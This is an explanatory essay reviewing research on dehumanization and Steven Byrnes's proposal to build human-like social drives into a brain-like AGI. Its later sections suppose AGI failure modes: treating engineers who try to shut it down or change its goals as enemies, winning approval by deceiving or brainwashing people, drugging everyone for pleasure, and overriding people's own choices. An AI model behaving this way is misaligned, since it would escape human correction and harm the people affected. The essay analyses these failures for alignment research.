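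*Killing Begets Killing* (2007), by Andy Martens and colleagues, comes closest to testing the whole sequence. Students dropped small bugs into what they believed was a grinding machine, though none died. Among students who saw some similarity between bugs and people, killing more in a practice task led them to kill more when they could set their own pace. In the last study, those who went on killing also felt better. This suggests that people may repeat a harm to make the first one seem acceptable. But they may do so without changing their minds about what the victim feels, so the findings are better evidence for a cycle of violence than for a cycle of dehumanization.

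The loop is more plausible when it passes from one person to another. A planter who tells his children that slaves soon forget their grief may be soothing his own conscience, but the children hear it as a fact about slaves before they have sold anyone. New guards can likewise learn from older ones that prisoners feel little. An excuse for the people who started a practice could then become one reason others continue it. Experiments like Castano and Giner-Sorolla's would miss this because they test whether people invent an excuse for themselves, and people in an established system of slavery or forced labour rarely need to.

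## What makes people deny minds to others, and what reverses it?

People may see less of a mind in others because they hate or fear them, or because they have no reason to think about what those others want or feel. Experimenters have linked this second kind of mind denial to having power, being with friends, and expecting sympathy to be a strain. Many of their experiments were small, and follow-up studies have given mixed results. Some remedies have been tested in larger, more careful studies, but these mostly measured opinions, and one of the better-tested effects was gone within a month.

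*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) explains the quieter kind of dehumanization by reversing a theory of why people see minds in pets, cars and robots. People do this more when the thing seems similar to themselves, when they need to predict what it will do, and when they want company. So even without ill will, they should see less mind in a homeless stranger whose life seems nothing like theirs, in a subordinate whose reactions they can safely ignore, or in anyone when they already have enough friends.

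### Power over other people

Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel were among the first to report that power makes people dehumanize others. *Power leads us to dehumanise others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes their three studies. In the first, 102 students read about Aurelia, an invented poor country. Those who felt more influential in their own lives rated its people as less civilized and more childish. In the second, students who had just written about having power over someone gave Aurelians lower ratings than students who had written about a supermarket visit did. The students who had written about power were also more willing to forcibly move slum-dwellers to an undeveloped region.

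In the third study, 50 students played a senior surgeon, a junior surgeon or a nurse and chose a treatment for a patient. Those in more senior roles more often chose the painful but more effective option, and the "senior surgeons" rated the patient as more passive and less sensitive. In the last two studies, the decision accounted for much of the link between power and lower ratings of the people affected. Power may have led students to make harsher choices, which they then excused by thinking less of those people.

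University investigators later found that Stapel had invented data for many of his papers. They examined this one and found no fraud in it. Devin Johnson (2023) notes in *Methodological and Theoretical Investigations of the Ascent of Human Scale* that the journal had not retracted it. But *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* reports that an independent team reproduced only some of the results of a different power experiment by Lammers, Stapel and a colleague, using 295 people instead of 113.

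The better evidence comes from *Less power = less human?* (Gwinn, Judd and Park, 2013), in which students interacted before rating each other. About 300 took part in two experiments, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013). In one, an assistant listed the strengths and weaknesses of job applicants and a manager decided whom to hire. In the other, one student proposed how to split a pot of money, and the second could either accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. The researchers assigned the roles at random.

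Students in the more powerful role of manager attributed fewer uniquely human traits, such as "ambitious", "imaginative" and "insecure", to their assistants than the assistants attributed to them. The managers did not evaluate their assistants more negatively, so dislike is an unlikely explanation. But an assistant who spends the session making lists has little chance to seem ambitious, so the managers may have been describing what they saw.

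It's also unclear whose opinion changed. Suppose two equals would each rate the other 60. If a manager rates an assistant 10 points lower than the assistant rates the manager, power may have lowered the manager's rating to 50, or the assistant's may have risen to 70. Gwinn acknowledged that the experiments couldn't distinguish these explanations. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2015) found in *The Impact of Power on Humanity* that people in low-power positions rated their own humanity lower than people in high-power positions rated theirs, so the weaker partner's perceptions do seem to change.

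In two preregistered studies using the Ascent scale, Johnson tested whether power is linked to dehumanizing others. In the first, 146 white Canadians wrote about having power over someone, about someone having power over them, or about the previous day, and then rated fifteen ethnic and religious groups. The writing topic made no significant difference to the ratings (*p* = 0.52). In the second, with 83 people, participants' general sense of power was almost unrelated to how far below their own group they rated the lowest groups (correlation 0.08, confidence interval −0.15 to 0.31). Support for hierarchy between groups was more strongly related to that gap (correlation 0.57).

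Both samples were a little smaller than planned and could have missed a small effect. Participants also only remembered a time when they were in charge, and had no power over the groups they rated (Sikhs or Muslims). The results count against the idea that feeling powerful makes people look down on outsiders in general, but they don't contradict Gwinn's finding about a person's own subordinate.

Some powerful people pay closer attention to their subordinates. Overbeck and Park (2001) ran three role-plays by email, and in the first two, participants in the powerful role were better at distinguishing less powerful people as individuals. In the third, powerful participants did this less well when their task made them responsible toward the organization rather than the people in it. A manager's goals may therefore matter more than the power itself.

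Fast and colleagues (2012) measured something closer to behaviour by letting participants choose tasks for a partner. Participants with power but low status chose the most demeaning tasks. This looks more like resentment than indifference, because someone who picks a demeaning task presumably expects the partner to be bothered by it.

### Friends in the room

Adam Waytz and Nicholas Epley argued that people who feel socially connected have less need to connect with others, and so think less about outsiders' minds. In the first three of their four experiments, described in Kellogg School of Management's *The connection disconnection* (2011), participants who had been thinking about someone close to them attributed fewer humanlike qualities to other people, or were more willing to say that treating people like animals is acceptable. One of the four experiments had only 35 participants, according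 to Pacific Standard's *Strong Social Bonds Promote Health, Belonging — and Torture*.

In the fourth experiment, participants sat with a friend or a stranger and saw photographs of eleven detainees, described as plotters of the September 11 attacks. Those with a friend dehumanized the detainees more and were more willing to endorse harming them, for example by waterboarding. But people may simply speak more freely beside a friend. Accused terrorists are also a poor test of indifference, because most Americans already had strong feelings about them.

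Later research gives the theory little support. A related idea is that lonely people see more mind in objects because they want company. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the original study using a plan that reviewers had approved in advance, and did not find enough evidence for this idea.

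*Understanding the support for gender-based harassment perpetrators* compared closeness to a perpetrator with empathy for him. Closeness had no significant effect on how much agency participants attributed to his victim (*p* = 0.77). But participants who empathized with the perpetrator attributed less agency to her than those who empathized with her (*p* = 0.009) or those in a control group (*p* = 0.049). The study defined agency as self-control and morality, so participants may have been blaming the victim rather than overlooking her mind. Still, empathy for the perpetrator seems to have mattered more than closeness to him.

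### The expected strain of empathy

Daryl Cameron, Lasana Harris and Keith Payne proposed in *The Emotional Cost of Humanity* (2016) that people deny minds to stigmatized people partly because they expect sympathy to be exhausting. Someone who walks past a homeless man without looking at him, for example, may be protecting himself from that exhaustion. In the paper's experiments, people who expected to find a stigmatized person's troubles draining attributed less mind to that person.

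A listener who expects a man's story to be upsetting must already suspect that the man is suffering. Denying his mind is therefore a way to avoid learning more, rather than hostility or plain indifference. It should weaken when listening is less of a burden, for example when nobody will ask for money afterwards.

Better-replicated evidence that motives can lead people to see less mind in others comes from research on animals. In *Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated research in which meat-eaters played down the minds of the animals they ate, and found the same pattern, but a weaker one. People may find it easier to doubt an animal's feelings than a person's because a person can describe them.

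### Threat and disgust

Propaganda often combines threat and disgust, which makes their effects hard to study separately. In 2013 Victoria Esses and colleagues reported an experiment in which some people saw a newspaper cartoon of immigrants bringing diseases into the country. They dehumanized immigrants more than people who saw a version without the diseases. The cartoon could have worked through fear or disgust, since disease is both dangerous and disgusting. *Dehumanization of outgroup members and cross-group interactions*, a 2023 review by Borinca, Van Assche and colleagues, links such portrayals to both subtle and blatant dehumanization.

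In 2013, Erin Buckels and Paul Trapnell tested the effect of disgust alone by sorting people into arbitrary groups and showing them disgusting, sad or neutral pictures. Only those who saw the disgusting pictures associated the other group with animals. Because the groups were arbitrary, neither threat nor old grudges could explain this. However, the researchers measured quick associations, and someone can link a group with animals without concluding that its members don't think or suffer.

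Markowitz and Slovic (2021) asked people for their reasons in *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*. They surveyed 672 Americans, 125 of whom rated illegal immigrants as less than fully human on a version of the Ascent scale. The table shows how many of those 125 agreed with each statement, by party.

| Statement about illegal immigrants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| They need punishment to teach them a lesson | 43.5% | 86.2% |
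| They are inferior to other people | 14.3% | 51.2% |
| They are unfamiliar to me | 31.8% | 52.4% |

Few Democrats gave low ratings, so their percentages are rough. In both parties, more people agreed about punishment than about inferiority, which points to hostility. People who gave low ratings felt much colder towards illegal immigrants (25 against 56 on a scale from 0 to 100, a difference of 1.07 standard deviations). But they also thought immigrants were less unhappy about American immigration policies, such as separating families (3.5 against 4.4 on an index of unhappiness, a difference of 0.90 standard deviations). This is close to denying experience, and it suggests that hostile people may discount suffering as well as condemn character.

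The ratings also depended on how participants entered them. Those who moved a slider placed immigrants at 91.1 per cent of full humanity on average, compared with 95.8 per cent among those who clicked on a picture (a difference of 0.28 standard deviations). Some low slider ratings may therefore be careless.

Hostility may lead to harsh treatment even without dehumanization. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports six preregistered studies in which thinking badly of someone's character predicted harsher punishment, while denying them human traits did not. Brennan found no dehumanization based on traits or emotions in a thesis of eleven studies with 1,748 participants. These results cast some doubt on Gwinn's experiments, which used trait ratings, though dislike cannot explain the difference Gwinn found.

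### Whether a gap in ability is enough

A gap in ability leads to mind denial only if the more capable person underestimates what the other can do, or concludes that someone who plans badly must also feel less. Thinking that a toddler can't plan a journey is not mind denial, because it is true.

*Perceiving Sophisticated Minds Influences* notes that people usually see animals as able to feel but limited in thought. Seeing a being as unintelligent is therefore not enough to make people doubt that it has feelings.

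Comparisons between human groups support a similar conclusion. According to *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026), people judge the groups that produce the weak medial prefrontal response to be low in both warmth and competence. In the 2006 imaging study, pictures of elderly and disabled people, whom Americans tend to consider kind but not very competent, did not have this effect. Low competence alone doesn't seem to produce the weak response, whatever that response means.

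Low status is more closely linked to denying experience, as in research by Trawalter and her colleagues on beliefs about Black people's pain. But status is different from ability, and people who assume that hardship toughens a person could believe it even of someone cleverer than themselves.

A wide gap in ability could also have an indirect effect, because people of very different abilities probably understand many things differently. *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups* (2024) found that imagining such differences led people to rate other groups lower on the Ascent scale. Dehumanizing a group could also lead people to imagine such differences. Low Ascent ratings mainly reflect opinions about reasoning and self-control, so the finding is little evidence of how much feeling people attribute to those groups.

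The standard of comparison can also change. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which people who interacted with machines that seemed emotionally intelligent saw those machines as more humanlike, and could then come to see other people as less human, even though those people had not become any less able.

A gap in ability is therefore probably enough to lower perceived agency, sometimes below its true level, but there is little evidence that it lowers perceived experience without dislike, low status or a motive to deny the person's mind. To test this properly, researchers would need to describe someone as much less able than the participant but equally likeable, harmless and independent, then ask separately what that person can plan and what they can feel. The power experiments did not test this because they gave unequal roles to students of similar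 ability.

### Asking what someone likes to eat

In a 2007 study, Harris and Fiske tried to reverse their own earlier imaging result. Participants in a scanner looked at pictures of people, including some from groups that disgusted them, and judged each person's age in one task and what food the person would like in the other. A brain region again responded weakly to the groups that disgusted participants, but it became active when participants thought about food preferences.

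Answering a question about food takes a few seconds and requires no affection, so the original response can't have reflected a fixed inability to see these people as having minds. But the study was small and measured responses only during the task. It doesn't show that guessing whether a homeless man liked carrots changed how participants thought about him the next day or led them to give him anything.

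Personal details may work in a similar way. In the thumb-breaking experiment, they made people less willing to hurt John, but only when people imagined doing it for money. In 2024, another team replicated one of the experiments by Rai and colleagues. A name or a question about lunch can give an indifferent person a reason to think about someone else's wishes. People who think that immigrants are dangerous need a different remedy, because they have already considered what immigrants want.

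### Contact between groups

Contact with a group can give people both evidence about it and a reason to think about it. Borinca and colleagues conclude that people with more positive contact dehumanize other groups less, both openly and subtly. The largest project they cite covered sixteen samples in five countries. In one of its comparisons, people who met members of another group online came to dehumanize that group less over time. In some experiments, even people who only imagined a pleasant conversation with an outsider attributed more human emotions to the outsider's group. Greater empathy and trust, and less anxiety about meeting outsiders, seem to explain part of the benefit.

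Surveys probably exaggerate the effect, because people who already respect a group are more willing to meet its members. The longer-term studies and experiments reduce this problem. Borinca and colleagues add that most of the research used participants from rich, Western countries. The studies also often measured success by people's stated willingness to have further contact, not by whether they went on to have it.

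The contact also has to be of the right kind. Years of daily contact did not stop American planters from selling the people they enslaved, or stop the Rwandans Straus interviewed from joining in the killing of Tutsi.

### Correcting beliefs about the other side

Correcting metadehumanization, the belief that another group dehumanizes one's own, may also reduce dehumanization when that belief is wrong. In 2016 Kteily and colleagues found that Americans dehumanized Muslims less when they read that Muslims recognized Americans' humanity. But *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta perceptions* reports that when later researchers compared such an article with a neutral one, it failed to reduce dehumanization in four of the five studies that measured it. A study that instead compares an article saying "they respect us" with one saying "they despise us" may find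 a difference only because the second article makes people angry.

Correcting an exaggerated belief has worked better than general reassurance. The same paper reports three preregistered studies, with 4,154 participants in total, in which people learned that another group dehumanized them less than they had thought. They then dehumanized that group less, and the effect was still present a week later. The effect may still be small, since with an average of almost 1,400 people per study, even a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations would usually be statistically significant.

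Another approach lets members of the despised group speak for themselves. *Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention* compared several interventions among 2,349 people. The successful one was a video in which young Muslims mocked hateful comments about a fire at a Muslim preschool. It reduced dehumanization of Muslims and, to a lesser extent, support for anti-Muslim policies, but both effects had subsided a month later. In a preregistered replication with 677 people, the video again reduced dehumanization but not support for the policies.

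Facts may need to accompany sympathetic portrayals. Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues reported in 2021 that a media intervention humanized migrants and increased empathy for them only if it also corrected misinformation about them. A viewer who is moved by a migrant's story but still believes most migrants are criminals can treat that migrant as an exception.

Researchers have shown that a short message can change how people rate a group, and that the effect can last for days. They have much less evidence that it changes how people vote, hire or treat members of that group. The failure to change policy views is a reason for caution, because it may be easier to persuade people that Muslims are fully human than to change their minds about how the government should treat them.

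## How would an AGI with human social drives come to care about a person?

Efforts to make people care more about strangers have to work with the instincts people already have, but the designer of an artificial mind could choose its instincts. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, a science non-profit, wants to find out how the brain makes people care about each other. He would then build an edited version of that mechanism into an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn to do roughly whatever a capable person can. He has in mind an AGI that learns much as the human brain does, which nobody has built.

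### Choosing drives instead of goals

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, that is higher when things go well. It becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Programmers write the reward function, the rule that produces this number.

Byrnes thinks the brain learns this way too. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses "reward" for a signal inside the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating causes, not the cheese itself. An innate drive is an inborn circuit that produces these signals, for example by making pain bad and food good. Desires are learned. If a thought was active just before a reward, the person comes to want what the thought was about. Desires fade if they stop predicting reward, which matters for the dispute with Millidge described below.

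The programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), Byrnes warns that an AGI with the wrong one would not care whether people live or die, and he says nobody yet knows what the right one is.

On the social-instinct route, designers would give an AGI drives like those that human kindness grows from, and rely on learning to turn them into concern for actual people. They would trust the AGI because they understood how its goals develop, without having chosen each goal. Another approach is to give the AGI a chosen goal, such as whatever people would want if they knew more, but Byrnes does not know how to install such a complicated goal.

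Giving an AGI human social drives is attractive mainly because those drives already lead humans to care about other people, at least some of the time. This is limited reassurance, since most slave traders and most of the men who shot villagers presumably had normal human drives too.

### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a part that steers, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this a remarkable synthesis of the research. The steering part contains the innate drives but doesn't understand the world. When someone hears that a friend is ill, the fact is only an unlabelled pattern in the learning part, and something has to connect that pattern to a drive.

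In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he proposes that the brain does this in six steps:

1. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person".
2. The brain learns which thoughts usually accompany the signal, so the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too.
3. The signal turns attention towards the other person and, for a fraction of a second, away from the state of one's own body. Any feeling the brain represents at that moment is probably the one the other person seems to have.
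4. A predictor that has learned from the person's own pleasure and distress identifies the feeling. Because the "person" signal is on, the steering part treats it as someone else's.
5. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether the other person's pleasure feels good or bad.
6. Arousal, a brief burst of alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake, makes the reaction stronger or weaker.

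Suppose Zoe is a bullying boss. An employee may learn to tense up whenever she comes in, which is his own reaction to her. In Step 4, he instead picks up on whether Zoe herself seems tense.

The circuit reacts only to what people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. In mind perception terms, it responds to experience and ignores agency, so a low opinion of someone's intelligence would not directly switch it off.

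As a simplification, the last steps amount to a multiplication:

reward = *P* × *F* × *A* × *S*

*P* is 1 if the "person" signal is on and 0 if it is off. *F* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *A* is arousal, and *S* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. The table uses invented numbers for four people who all seem equally unhappy.

| Who seems unhappy | *P* | *F* | *A* | *S* | Reward |
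|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly neighbour | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| A friendly boss | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | −4 | −6 |
| An enemy | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −4 | +2 |
| Someone who doesn't register as a person | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | 0 |

The last two rows show the difference between cruelty and indifference. An enemy's misery is pleasant to the observer, while the misery of someone the observer doesn't see as a person has no effect.

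Byrnes leaves open how the brain sets *F*. He suggests that other circuits are involved, and that people who bring good things, such as food when one is hungry, come to count as friends. He also doubts that arousal acts only as a multiplier, because very strong arousal can be unpleasant in itself. To illustrate how much the stakes matter, he mentions that his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolized him.

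### Four kinds of reward

Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want my friends to be happy | Approval Reward: I want my friends to like and admire me |
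| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

The same mechanism also explains the right-hand column. When Zoe looks someone in the eye, her gaze sets off his "person" signal while she is thinking about him. If she seems pleased, she is probably pleased with him. After many such moments, he comes to want her good opinion as well as her happiness.

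Byrnes thinks people who have a lot of sympathy often don't have a strong wish for approval, and vice versa, even if one circuit produces both. He attributes this to what sets off the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a person across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would learn to seek approval more than to feel sympathy. If so, people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes says he has not checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

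### Why imagined suffering hurts

People can feel distressed about a friend in hospital without seeing her. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains this using the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for a spider that somebody says is behind the sofa. If the bad signal came only from seeing the spider, a person could feel better by closing his eyes, and would soon learn to do so.

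In Byrnes's account, the brain avoids this because it generalizes both before and after it produces the reward. It learns which thoughts go with spiders, and those thoughts can then trigger the same inborn reaction. That reaction is a real punishment, so the person keeps treating hidden spiders as bad. Likewise, the thought of a friend in pain switches on the "person" signal and produces a real negative reward, even if she is far away.

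The same arrangement gives people a reason to avoid such thoughts, which is one of several ways that Sympathy Reward can fail.

### How much of this is neuroscience

Byrnes is most confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictors. He feels fairly good about the steps that read another person's feelings, but calls the complete circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". He still describes his answer as a sketch in the revised *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint from May 2026. He draws on research into the superior colliculus (a part of the brainstem that detects simple visual patterns), learning in the amygdala, and how the brainstem controls attention. These findings support individual parts of the circuit, but they don't show that the brain connects them the way he proposes.

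He can't say which neurons carry the "person" signal or the friend-or-enemy setting, though he guesses both are in the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness with two groups of cells that suppress each other, and he expects the friend and enemy settings to work similarly. He thinks the predictor for other people's feelings may be in the medial prefrontal cortex, where Harris and Fiske found the weak but ambiguous response to homeless people, or in the nearby cingulate cortex.

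Research on rats gives some support to the compassionate half of the circuit. Byrnes cites a 2015 study in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and a 2014 study in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. But he admits that rats may simply enjoy hearing another rat's happy squeak, which they could do without reading its feelings. He also found no clear evidence that rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they hate, as they would if they had the spiteful half.

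A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that someone can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes thinks people can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on which aspect they attend to. This could explain the compassion, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any reaction will fit it until somebody finds a separate way to measure whether a person is seen as a friend or an enemy. As a first step towards testing the circuit, Byrnes suggests finding the brain's face detector and examining the cells it sends signals to.

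### The edited version

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes giving an AGI versions of Sympathy and Approval Reward and leaving out the two hostile drives. In the formula above, *F* would then never fall below zero, so the AGI could never enjoy anyone's suffering. It could still be indifferent if *P* or *A* were close to zero. Leaving out the hostile drives might also have side effects, since a sense of fairness may develop from the same reactions as jealousy, a possibility Byrnes has raised.

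Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in a powerful machine. An AGI that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to tables and drug them. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward keeps people from doing such things by making them take pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes. But an AGI that wanted admiration might get it by deceiving or brainwashing people. He thinks pride in its own honesty could prevent this, but only under conditions he is still trying to work out.

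He has rough ideas about how to build each part:

- Ordinary software for recognizing faces and speech could switch on the "person" signal.
- The AGI could learn about people's emotions from large amounts of video. Programmers could then look inside it for the concepts it had formed and label them.
- People could talk to the AGI and show when they were pleased with it, and programmers could choose whose approval counted.

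Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI to people and not to animals, expecting it to treat animals well because most people want that.

An AGI with a faithful copy of human drives might still not behave like a human, because it would not grow up in a human body and culture or at human speed. Byrnes therefore thinks designers would need to understand how each drive develops before relying on it.

### Whether empathy would arise anyway

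All this work might be unnecessary if the ability to learn were enough to produce empathy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for something close to this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). A brain can't experience every situation, so it has to learn to predict how rewarding a new one will be. It also uses many of the same concepts for itself and for others, since storing "my pain" and "her pain" as unrelated ideas would take about twice the memory and data. When it sees her in pain, it therefore draws on what it learned from its own pain and predicts something bad, as if the pain were its own. Millidge argues that this mistake is the basis of empathy, and that evolution then strengthened it towards some individuals and weakened it towards others.

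On this theory, people should empathize more with those who resemble them, and empathy should be common among mammals. Millidge cites evidence for both, including rats that gave up food when taking it would have shocked another rat. But these findings fit Byrnes's theory too, because evolution could have given many social mammals a dedicated circuit.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replied that brains are good at assigning different values to similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody who has tasted both keeps liking one just because they like the other. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are even easier to tell apart.

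Further learning could remove the mistake. Suppose a learner predicts reward by adding two numbers, *w* if anyone is eating chocolate and *v* if the eater is the learner itself. Eating chocolate gives it a reward of 1. If it has only ever seen itself eat chocolate, it may set *w* and *v* to 0.5 each. When it first watches someone else eat chocolate, it then predicts a reward of 0.5, which is Millidge's effect. But watching gives it no reward, so further learning moves *w* to 0 and *v* to 1, which makes both predictions correct. The learner still uses the same concept of eating for itself and others, but it no longer cares whether the other person gets any chocolate.

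Byrnes had already used chocolate to make this objection in the comments on Millidge's post. Millidge agreed that such learning happens a lot, and that people lose empathy with age and experience. He thought that where empathy lasts, another mechanism might turn the first reaction into a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person was a friend or an enemy. That mechanism is close to Byrnes's own circuit. Millidge also told another commenter that strong optimization would probably remove the effect, and said he was offering it only as a starting signal for designers to build on.

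Byrnes and Millidge therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Byrnes accepts that people use overlapping concepts for their own feelings and other people's, and his proposed circuit depends on that overlap. Both also think a mind can understand someone's suffering perfectly without caring about it. Byrnes has the stronger argument about what sustains empathy in adults, because Millidge's reply needs an additional mechanism too.

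In his 2026 notes, though, Byrnes suggests that some of a person's own pleasures may permanently affect how he feels about others. A man who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers, and then take pride in being one. Byrnes used to attribute this partly to a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, which a clever AGI would correct. He now suspects that thoughts about oneself and others interfere with each other in a way that greater intelligence may not correct, but he is still unsure of the details. If he is right, a little of the spillover Millidge described might last, although Approval Reward would still have to turn the man's admiration into pride.

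A learner might also keep caring about other people because their welfare does predict its own. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* suggested this for social animals whose young depend on the group. Byrnes answered that his parents' health and happiness served his own interests when he was small, but no longer did once he could support himself. People drop many childhood habits when their circumstances change, so he saw no reason why caring about his parents would last without an innate drive. An AGI might likewise learn to value people's welfare while it depended on them for electricity and repairs, and stop once it could manage without them.

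## Could a humanlike AGI come to see far less capable people as lacking full minds?

An AGI with human social drives could come to see far less capable people as lacking full minds, but it might more easily know that they suffer and not be moved by it. Steven Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail, and most don't require a false belief about what the sufferer feels. The speed, power and distance from people that might come with greater intelligence could cause such failures, though greater intelligence would not do so by itself.

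The argument rests mainly on a brain circuit that Byrnes himself calls speculative.

### Five ways for sympathy to fail

*Social drives 1* gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of a "false negative", a failure to feel sympathy for someone who deserves it. The table lists Byrnes's five causes of false negatives alongside features of an AGI's situation that might produce them. His list is about humans, so the third column, which applies it to AGI, goes beyond what he wrote.

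| What goes wrong | How it works in people | Possible trigger in an AGI | Must the AGI think people feel less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not paying attention | The sufferer never comes to mind | Thinking much faster than people | No |
| Not registering a person | Attention falls on a deformity instead of the face, or the sufferer seems like an automaton | Knowing people only through data | No, but it may react as if they felt nothing |
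| Seeing an enemy | The sufferer's pain starts to seem good | Conflict over being shut down | No |
| Seeing someone unimportant | Little seems to be at stake, so sympathy is weak | No longer needing people | No |
| Believing the sufferer is fine | Sympathy follows how someone seems to be doing | Profiting from people's losses | Yes, at least about how they feel now |

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines an AGI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person. If someone took a minute to answer its question, the wait would be like 100 minutes to the AGI. It would presumably turn to other work, and people might take up very little of its attention. It might also make decisions that affected millions of people without thinking about any one of them. Byrnes gives a similar explanation for people's weak response to news of a distant earthquake, which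 is that a written report is several steps removed from the sight or sound of a person.

Those sights and sounds matter because, in Byrnes's theory, the brain learns from them to react to absent people too. A lending program that received only lists of its borrowers' payment dates would have much less to learn from.

Dealing with people in bulk is more likely than superior intelligence to make an AGI see them as lacking full minds. To predict what one woman will do in an unfamiliar situation, even a very intelligent AGI would usually have to work out what she wants, and that would make her seem less like a machine. But it could predict a city's demand for electricity without representing anybody's wish for a hot meal.

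Conflict could arise if engineers tried to switch the AGI off or change its goals. Byrnes thinks people tend to start seeing someone as an enemy when that person causes them unpleasant feelings, and an AGI with the full set of human drives might react to the engineers in the same way. If it did, it would still attribute minds to them, because it would enjoy their distress and so would have to believe they could feel it.

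Seeing people as unimportant comes closest to what they fear from a far more capable machine. In the simplified formula for Byrnes's circuit, the reward from someone's feelings is *P* × *F* × *A* × *S*, where *A* reflects how much seems to be at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI gets a reward of 1 for finishing a job on time, but finishing it will make a friendly person unhappy (*P* = 1, *F* = 0.5, *S* = −4).

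| How much she seems to matter | Reward from sympathy | Reward from the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| *A* = 0.1 | −0.2 | +1 | +0.8 |

The AGI abandons the job in the first case and finishes it in the second. It estimates her unhappiness at −4 both times, so teaching it more about her feelings would not change its choice.

In this account, *A* falls when the AGI has little to gain or lose from a person, however capable that person is. A slow-witted person who could switch the AGI off would matter to it a good deal, while a genius who could neither help nor hurt it might not. Experiments give only mixed support to the idea that power makes people overlook others' minds, but none of the participants had anything like the power of such a machine.

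An AGI that ran a factory and was rewarded for profit would have a motive to believe that the workers were content. The workers might make this mistake easier by hiding their distress from a manager they depended on. Frederick Douglass met Northerners who took slaves' singing as a sign of happiness, even though they had no financial reason to believe it. Byrnes also describes misguided sympathy, in which someone wants for others what he would enjoy himself, so an AGI that never tired might sincerely suppose that nobody minds working nights.

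### Why looking away pays

Byrnes goes further and argues that feeling sympathy gives people an incentive to avoid it. Someone who sympathizes with a suffering person finds her suffering unpleasant, so anything that stops the unpleasant feeling is a relief, whether or not it helps her. Suppose that watching her suffer brings a reward of −2, that helping her ends her suffering but brings −0.5 because it takes effort, and that looking away brings 0. Looking away then brings the highest reward.

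Looking away is the simplest method, but people can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, not really a person, unimportant, or doing fine. Byrnes thinks all of these happen. Unlike the excuses people make after doing harm, these methods don't require guilt, so even a bystander who has done nothing wrong has a motive to use them. This fits the experiments in which people attributed less mind to a stigmatized person when they expected his troubles to exhaust them.

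An AGI that plans ahead might not learn to look away as people do. If it had learned to want people to be happy, it might reject a plan to ignore them, just as a man who wants his friend to recover would refuse a pill that made him feel better by making him forget she was ill. This is a good objection, but people don't usually plan to look away. They glance elsewhere, feel better, and do it again the next time. An AGI that kept learning from its rewards could acquire the habit in the same way, without ever deciding that ignoring people was a good idea.

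The puzzle for Byrnes is why anyone ever does pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests several reasons:

- People like to think of themselves as compassionate, because others admire compassion.
- Anxiety drags their attention back to the problem.
- Other drives, including love and a general interest in people, keep them involved.

An AGI built to his current plan would have only some of these. He would include Approval Reward and would probably make paying attention to people rewarding in itself. He would leave love and most other social drives out of the first such AGI, though he says he doesn't feel strongly about it. In the example, an approval reward of 1 for helping would raise the score of helping from −0.5 to +0.5, making it better than looking away. So Approval Reward would have to supply more of the motivation to help in the AGI than it does in a person.

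### Worse at planning, or less able to feel

Slaveholders who said that the people they enslaved could neither reason properly nor feel deeply were wrong about both. An AGI that judged people worse than itself at planning and reasoning could be right, in which case its judgement would not be mind denial.

An AGI might wrongly infer from "she plans less well than I do" that "she can't run her own life". A woman who loses every game of chess to a computer can still choose her own career. Colonial writers compared Africans to children to justify ruling them, and an AGI that made the same comparison might make people's decisions for them even while feeling great sympathy for them. Sympathy Reward would not restrain it, because that reward depends on how people feel, not on whether they control their own lives.

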